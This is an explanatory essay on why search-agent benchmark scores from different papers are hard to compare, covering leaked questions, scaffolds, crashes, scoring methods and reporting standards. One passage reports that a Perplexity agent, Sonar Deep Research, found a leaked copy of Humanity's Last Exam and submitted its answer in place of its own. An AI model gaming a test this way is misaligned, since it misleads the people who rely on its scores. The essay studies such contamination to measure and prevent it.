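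Other teams have filtered BrowseComp further. *CORE* (2026), a paper on a search agent, uses all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and two filtered versions. One has 232 questions whose evidence is in Wikipedia. Models train heavily on Wikipedia, so they may answer more of these from memory. The other keeps a question only if a separate collection of 553 million web documents supports every step of the reasoning. Each filter favours questions that suit its collection, so scores on these versions aren't estimates of scores on the original BrowseComp.

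### How an agent finds the answers by accident

An agent often searches for a phrase from the question it is trying to answer. If someone has posted a copy of the benchmark online, a search engine may rank that page highly because it contains the same phrase. The page may also show the reference answer right next to the question.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of such leaks. In the mildest, the search results only show a web address containing the benchmark's name or a question number. In a more serious leak, the agent finds material about the question that narrows the search. In the worst, it finds both the question and the answer.

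In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, measured leaks for three search agents from Perplexity. They recorded the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and "hle". Hugging Face hosts public datasets, including copies of the exam that users had posted.

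| Agent | Questions completed | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.4% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.4% |

This simple method misses copies on other websites and copies under another name. It could also flag an unrelated page, since the word "athlete" contains "hle". Even a correct match doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer, but some agents clearly did. In one transcript, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer with the one in a copy of the exam and submitted the copy's answer.

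Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on its flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which is much better evidence that the copies had helped.

The repeat run mattered even more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the flagged questions, so it had gained from the leaks there too. Comparing flagged questions with the others did not show this, because the agents did no better on the flagged ones.

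Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaked questions. When Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages from before the exam's release, scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Some of that drop could come from losing access to copies and discussions of the questions on other sites, but the limit also excludes new research that an agent could legitimately use.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that leaked answers are a problem for BrowseComp as well.

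### How much can 3% of the questions add?

Suppose an agent would answer 30% of the exam's 2,500 questions correctly without leaks, but it finds copies of 84 of them. If those 84 are of average difficulty, it would get about 25 of them right without help, and it gets 725 of the other 2,416 right. Its score depends on how much the copies help and how the tester handles them.

| Treatment of the 84 questions | Correct answers | Score |
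|---|---|---|
| Count them, if the agent copies every answer | 809 of 2,500 | 32.4% |
| Count them, if the copies raise accuracy by 15 points | 763 of 2,500 | 30.5% |
| Run them again with the copies blocked | 750 of 2,500 | 30.0% |
| Drop them | 725 of 2,416 | 30.0% |
| Mark them all wrong | 725 of 2,500 | 29.0% |

Leaks on this scale can add at most 2.4 points to this agent's score, and the measured 15-point effect would add about half a point. Stronger agents have less to gain because they would have answered more of the leaked questions correctly anyway. At 60% accuracy, the leaks could add at most 1.3 points. That could still change the order of two closely matched agents, but it can't explain a ten-point lead.

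Marking the questions wrong overcorrects, because the agent might have solved some of them honestly. Dropping them works in this example only because their difficulty is average.

Suppose a second agent would solve the same 750 questions, but its search tool can't read the site with the copies. The tester drops 84 questions for the first agent and none for the second, whose score stays at 30.0%. If the first agent would have solved only 8 of its 84, its score becomes 742 / 2,416 = 30.7%, and it appears to be ahead of the second agent even though the two are equally good. If it would have solved 42, its score becomes 29.3% and it appears to be behind.

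Such a difference between tools is realistic. Han and colleagues found that agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages. The number of flagged questions differed even among the three Perplexity agents, and the total flagged for at least one of them could be anywhere from 86 to 250.

A fairer method is to drop a question from every agent's score if it was flagged for any agent. But whenever a new agent found another leak, the tester would have to drop that question too and recalculate the old scores. Rerunning the flagged questions with the leaked copies blocked keeps the set of questions the same for every agent.

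### What each remedy misses

Blocking known sites takes little effort and prevents some leaks, but it works only for copies that the tester knows about, and people can post new ones at any time. Restricting access to the official dataset has the same weakness, because the copies that Han and colleagues found came from other users. Some of those users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a benchmark out of their training data.

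A tester can also search the transcripts afterwards for the text of each question. This catches exact copies on any site, but it misses paraphrases unless a person or another model reads the transcripts. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open agents publish complete transcripts so that outsiders can check them, but they warn that published search logs can spread the questions further.

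An agent that searches a fixed collection of documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, can't find leaked copies of the questions unless the collection included them from the start. But fixing the collection doesn't remove what a model learned in training, which Chen and colleagues suspect may have helped GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

Hidden answers give the best protection against both kinds of leak, as long as they stay hidden. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept some questions private partly for this reason, so that they can compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. This comparison can reveal only large effects, because for an agent that scores about 50%, detecting a 3-point difference between two separate sets with 80% probability would take about 4,400 questions in each. Secrecy also makes wrong answers harder to find, because outsiders such as FutureHouse can check only the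 answers they can see.

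## When can scores from different papers be compared?

Two teams' scores may not be comparable even if both teams test agents on the same questions and block the same leaked copies. The teams may use different scaffolds, tools and budgets, and may mark and average the answers differently. Some of these differences change a score more than testing on most of the usual subsets does.

### One model, three scaffolds

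*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured how much the scaffold affects scores when the model and the questions stay the same. It tested five models in three scaffolds on all 139 GAIA validation questions at Levels 1 and 2. Each model had three attempts at each question in each scaffold, for a planned total of 6,255. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and marked every answer with the official GAIA scorer.

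- In ReAct, a single loop, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles. It writes a short plan, carries it out, then reviews the answer and can send it back for more work.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a detailed plan without tools, then starts afresh and follows it.

The table shows accuracy on Level 2, leaving out attempts that a software fault cut short.

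| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus's score changed by 28 points depending on the scaffold. A different model scored highest with each scaffold, so three papers that each used one of them could rank three different models first. Some of these leads may be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points.

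The 28 points are hard to interpret because the ReAct scaffold had different tools from the other two. It used a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct reflect differences in both the loop and the tools.

The other two scaffolds, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor, had identical tools. Opus's scores with the two differed by 1 point, but Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. No fixed correction could convert scores from one scaffold to the other, because the effect of switching depends on the model.

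This also weakens one of Starace's main conclusions. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but rejected the prediction partly because Opus had the largest gap on Level 2. With equal tools, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are 26, 3 and 1 points, shrinking as predicted.

Starace's main measure, the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, also exaggerates small effects because it can't be negative. For GPT-5.5 it is 5.8 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 13.2, which Starace counts as borderline evidence of a real effect. But judging by the study's paired intervals, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average. The interval for the direct comparison of GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds also includes zero.

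### Should a crashed attempt count as wrong?

During the tests, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library didn't recognise, which ended many attempts early. This affected only the Claude models in the two scaffolds with the search tool. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater and none with ReAct.

| Treatment of the 43 attempts | Planner-Actor-Rater | ReAct | Gap in points |
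|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 180 of 258, 69.8% | 144 of 258, 55.8% | 14.0 |
| Leave them out | 180 of 215, 83.7% | 144 of 258, 55.8% | 27.9 |
| Count them as right, as an upper limit | 223 of 258, 86.4% | 144 of 258, 55.8% | 30.6 |

Leaving out the crashed attempts doubles the gap from 14 to 28 points. Counting them as wrong is too harsh, because Opus didn't cause the crashes, but leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. Starace traces the crashes to attempts where the scaffold had already removed earlier web pages from the context. Such attempts are long and probably involve harder questions, so the true gap is probably between the two figures.

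On Level 1, the best scaffold for Opus depends on whether crashes count as wrong. ReAct scores 83.0% either way, while planner-then-executor scores 70.4% if crashes count as wrong and 83.6% if they don't count.

### Three scores from the same 555 attempts

Ma and colleagues ran their Traverse agent three times on each of their 185 BrowseComp questions and published the result in three forms. They did the same for a version that compresses its context automatically when the context is nearly full. The normal version decides when to compress.

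| Version | Avg@3 | Majority vote | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to compress | 65.2% | 68.1% | 76.2% |
| Automatic compression | 55.0% | 56.2% | 68.1% |

The normal version scores 8 to 12 points higher than the automatic version on every measure. But if one paper reported the normal version's avg@3 (65.2%) and another reported the automatic version's pass@3 (68.1%), the automatic version would appear to be better.

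The three scores also show how consistent the agent is. They correspond to 362 correct attempts out of 555, 126 questions with a correct majority answer, and 141 questions with at least one correct attempt. Assuming the majority answer was correct only when at least two of the three attempts were, the agent solved 95 questions three times, 31 twice, 15 once and 44 never.

Pass@3 is so far below the 96% expected from independent attempts with equal chances of success because of those 44 questions. Readers can't convert one measure into another without knowing how often an agent fails the same question again. The counts imply an ICC of about 0.63, lower than GPT-5's on most of GAIA, so random variation between attempts at the same question makes up a larger share of the variance here.

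None of these scores can be compared with Traverse's 72.8% on all 1,266 questions, because the agent verified its answers only in the full run. But Ma and colleagues could show how well the subset represents the full set without a new run, by publishing the full run's score on those 185 questions.

### What an agent does when its context is full

Several developers have published more than one BrowseComp score for the same model or agent, each with a different way of managing context. Two of the pairs of scores below come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard (2026), which collects published scores.

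| Agent or model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 45.5%, structured summary | 64.6%, discard-all | 19.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0%, standard | 67.5%, with context management | 15.5 |
| Yunque DeepResearch | 52.1%, without its memory module | 62.5%, with it | 10.4 |
| Traverse, 185 questions | 55.0%, automatic compression | 65.2%, agent decides | 10.3 |
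| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.0%, simple folding | 78.6%, discard-all | 9.6 |

Discard-all is the crudest of these methods. When the context fills up, the scaffold deletes the agent's work and restarts the agent from the question. Xie and colleagues argue against training an agent this way, because the agent has to rediscover facts it has already verified. They built QUEST to carry forward a summary that separates trusted, doubtful and contradicted claims. But QUEST scored much higher on BrowseComp with discard-all.

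A fresh start probably helps partly by freeing the agent from a wrong lead. It also gives the agent something close to another attempt, so part of the gain may come from more searching. The same may be true of Traverse's gain, since the version that decided for itself averaged 218 turns per question and the automatic one averaged 112.

Running 200 BrowseComp questions instead of all of them gives a sampling error of about 6 points, and every difference in the table is larger than that. A reader who checks only whether two papers used the same questions could therefore miss the main reason their scores differ.

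### A published score that another team couldn't reproduce

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST-35B from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. To show how much their training had improved the model, they first tried to reproduce Alibaba's published scores for the original model on BrowseComp and on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. They followed Alibaba's description of its context management, used the official tool-call format and gave the model the same tools as QUEST, but their scores were consistently lower than Alibaba's.

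Xie and colleagues suspect undisclosed differences in the prompts, tool definitions or context management. Another possible cause is how the scaffold handles websites that block automated visitors. An agent that gets an error page instead of the article may miss the question, however capable its model is. The team couldn't identify the cause, so it tested the original model in QUEST's own setup and used the resulting score as its baseline.

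This was a sensible choice for measuring the effect of training. Alibaba's published BrowseComp score for the original model is 61.0%. Compared with that score, QUEST's 45.5% would suggest that training made the model much worse, and its 64.6% would suggest a gain of 3.6 points. Neither difference shows the effect of training alone, because the scaffolds differ.

### Baselines copied from other papers

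Most comparison tables include scores measured by other teams. Cai and colleagues took 13 of the 15 BrowseComp scores in their main table from other teams' reports. They mark these 13 with asterisks so that readers can tell them apart from the scores Cai and colleagues measured themselves.

One of the two scores they did measure is Gemini 3 Pro's. The model scored 52.5% in a plain ReAct loop and 62.5% in their Yunque scaffold, a gain of 10 points. Compared with Google's own score of 59.2%, the gain would be 3.3 points. The first comparison is better evidence of what the scaffold adds to a simple loop, provided the loop worked properly. The second is more relevant to someone deciding whether Yunque improves on the best setup already available.

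Copied scores can also come from different tests of the same model. Cai and colleagues list GPT-5 at 54.9% on BrowseComp, which is OpenAI's figure, while Xie and colleagues list it at 59.9%. Chen and colleagues got the same 59.9% for GPT-5 with Google Search in their work on BrowseComp-Plus. If Xie and colleagues copied that score, it probably covers 830 questions instead of the full 1,266.

The GAIA column in Zhang and colleagues' main table shows how similar numbers can hide different tests. Three agents have almost the same score:

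- NIS-Agent with GPT-4.1 has 67.88%, which is 112 correct answers out of 165.
- BrowseMaster has 68.00%, which fits 70 out of 103.
- AWorld has 67.89%. Zhang and colleagues mark this as a score on the 103 text-only questions, but no number of correct answers out of 103 gives it. It would fit 74 out of 109.

These agents probably answered three different lists of questions, so their near tie is very weak evidence that they perform equally well. In the same paper's BrowseComp table, NIS-Agent scored 25.0% on 200 random questions, while OpenAI's Deep Research has a published score of 51.5% on the full set. The 26.5-point gap is several times the sampling error, so Deep Research clearly did better as a complete system, despite the different question sets.

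### Search services, budgets and judges

Parallel, a company that sells web search for AI agents, tested several search services in the same scaffold, with GPT-5.4 and at most 25 tool calls. According to Steel.dev's leaderboard, the agent scored 53% and 51% on BrowseComp with two of Parallel's own services, 42% with Tavily and 40% with Exa. Parallel has an interest in this result, but BrowseComp-Plus similarly found that a better retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points.

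OpenAI reports a BrowseComp score of 82.7% for GPT-5.4, almost 30 points above Parallel's best result with the same model. Parallel's limit of 25 tool calls probably explains part of the gap, but OpenAI also used a very high reasoning effort and its own search tools.

The effect of a computing budget is clearer in the results for Parallel's research agent. Four versions, called Ultra, Ultra2x, Ultra4x and Ultra8x, scored 45%, 51%, 56% and 58% on the same 100 random questions. If the names reflect the computation used, using eight times as much added 13 points, and the last doubling added only 2 of those.

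Steel.dev ranks these 100-question results alongside full-set scores. Ultra8x is in 35th place with 58%, but its margin of error is about 9 points, so it could have placed from about 26th to 46th on the full set.

Papers vary widely in how many tool calls or turns they allow per attempt. Cai and colleagues stopped each attempt after 75 tool calls, while Ma and colleagues allowed 512 turns. Traverse used 218 turns on average, so it would probably score much lower under the 75-call limit.

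Papers also use different models to judge answers, but this probably matters less. Ma and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for BrowseComp and GAIA, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B, and Cai and colleagues used GPT-4o for BrowseComp. If two judges disagree on 3% of answers, their scores for the same answers can differ by at most 3 points. The judge that Liu and colleagues tested disagreed with most human annotators on 2.7% of answers.

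A judge's instructions can still lead it to grade particular questions wrongly. Ma and colleagues told their BrowseComp judge to accept the items of a list in any order. One GAIA question asks which fruits in a painting were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu, listed clockwise from the top. A judge with that instruction would accept the right fruits in the wrong order.

### When the subset matters most

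The table lists the effect of different subsets alongside the other differences between papers. The effects for the two random samples are for a hypothetical agent that scores about 50%.

| What differs | Example | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only questions or the full set | Six systems on Humanity's Last Exam | 0 to 2.3 |
| Judge | Liu and colleagues' judge against human annotators | Up to 2.7 |
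| 200 random questions or the full set | BrowseComp | ±6.4 |
| 103 text-only questions with a judge, or 165 with exact match | MiroMind's trained models on GAIA | 7 to 9 |
| Repaired or original questions | Six models on Humanity's Last Exam | 8 to 12 |
| Pass@3 or avg@3 | Traverse on 185 BrowseComp questions | 11 |
| 60 random questions or the full set | BrowseComp | ±12.4 |
| Search service | GPT-5.4 in Parallel's scaffold | Up to 13 |
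| Context management | Five agents on BrowseComp | 10 to 19 |
| Scaffold, with the same tools | Five models on GAIA Level 2 | 1 to 26 |

When two papers report scores on Humanity's Last Exam, whether each used only the text questions usually matters much less than whether the agents had tools and whether the questions had been corrected. On GAIA, comparing a score on the 103-question subset with one on all 165 questions can produce a gap as large as many of the improvements that papers report, so this is the first thing to check. On BrowseComp, testing on a sample of 200 questions usually shifts a score less than changing the context management or search service does, but a sample of 60 can shift it just as much.

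When a single paper compares two versions of an agent using the same tools, judge and budget, most of the differences that complicate comparisons between papers disappear, and the main uncertainty comes from the small number of questions. A paired test on the same questions removes much of that uncertainty too.

Readers can calculate sampling error from the score and the number of questions, unlike the other effects in the table, such as that of an unfamiliar scaffold.

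### QUEST against Traverse on BrowseComp

QUEST-35B and Traverse-35B are unusually good candidates for a comparison between papers, because both teams started from the same model.

| | QUEST-35B | Traverse-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Questions | All 1,266 | All 1,266 |
| Original model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| When the context is full | Discard-all | Discard-all, but the agent can compress its context earlier |
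| Course of an attempt | Searches until it answers | Lists criteria, searches, verifies its answer and may search again |
| Tools | Google Search, Google Scholar, page reader, Python | Web search, page reader, two memory tools |
| Training questions | Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from web research | Built from a knowledge graph and web pages |

Traverse leads by 8.2 points, or about 104 questions. Even if the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is only ±3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Different judges are also unlikely to explain it. If the judges disagreed on 3% of answers, and every disagreement favoured Traverse, correcting for this would still leave a lead of more than 5 points.

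Traverse did better than QUEST on these questions as a complete system, but its training wasn't necessarily better. The teams changed the training, scaffold and tools together, and changing the context management alone moved QUEST's score by 19 points.

Verification could account for most of Traverse's 8.2-point lead over QUEST or for only a small part of it. Without verification, Traverse scored 65.2%, almost the same as QUEST, but that score comes from only 185 questions and has a margin of about ±5.6 points as an estimate of the full-set score.

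QUEST and Traverse have similar scores on GAIA. Xie and colleagues report 80.8% for QUEST on the 103 text-only questions. Ma and colleagues report 80.3% for Traverse without saying which questions they used, but their unrounded score, 80.26%, is consistent with 248 correct attempts out of 309, which would be three attempts at each of the same 103 questions. With so few questions, a half-point difference is no evidence that either agent is better.

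Comparing the training itself would require running both models in the same scaffold, with the same tools and limits. Xie and colleagues have released QUEST's model, so another team could run it in Traverse's scaffold. Running each model in both scaffolds would also show whether either model depends on the scaffold it was trained with.

### The minimum a paper should report

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from missing details that would take less than a page to publish:

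- The identifiers of the questions. A label such as "GAIA" or "text-only" isn't enough. Identifiers let others run the same list without spreading the questions themselves.
- The sampling seed and the method of drawing the sample. A seed gives the same sample only if the questions are in the same order, so Starace also published the ordered list of GAIA identifiers.
- The number of attempts per question, how the score combines them, and whether crashes, timeouts and refusals count as wrong.
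- A 95% interval, along with what it estimates: the full-set score or general ability. With repeated attempts, the calculation should treat each question as one unit.
- The judge's exact version and prompt, or the program used for exact match.
- The tools, including the search service, any models that summarise pages, the limits on steps, time and tokens, and the method of context management.
- The blocked sites and the dates of the runs. Ma and colleagues mention domain blocking as one of their fixed settings but don't name the domains.
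- For every baseline, whether the authors ran it themselves or copied it, and which questions it covers.

A table with the result of every attempt at every question would be even more useful, because others could use it to run paired tests and recalculate the score for any subset.

A paper can report the essentials in a few lines, as in this invented example: "The agent scored 65.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions (identifiers attached, seed 7), with one attempt at each. The 95% interval for its general ability is 58% to 71%. GPT-4o judged the answers with the attached prompt. The agent used Google Search, a page reader and discard-all, with at most 75 tool calls. Timeouts counted as wrong. We blocked Hugging Face and ran the test from 3 to 5 November 2026."
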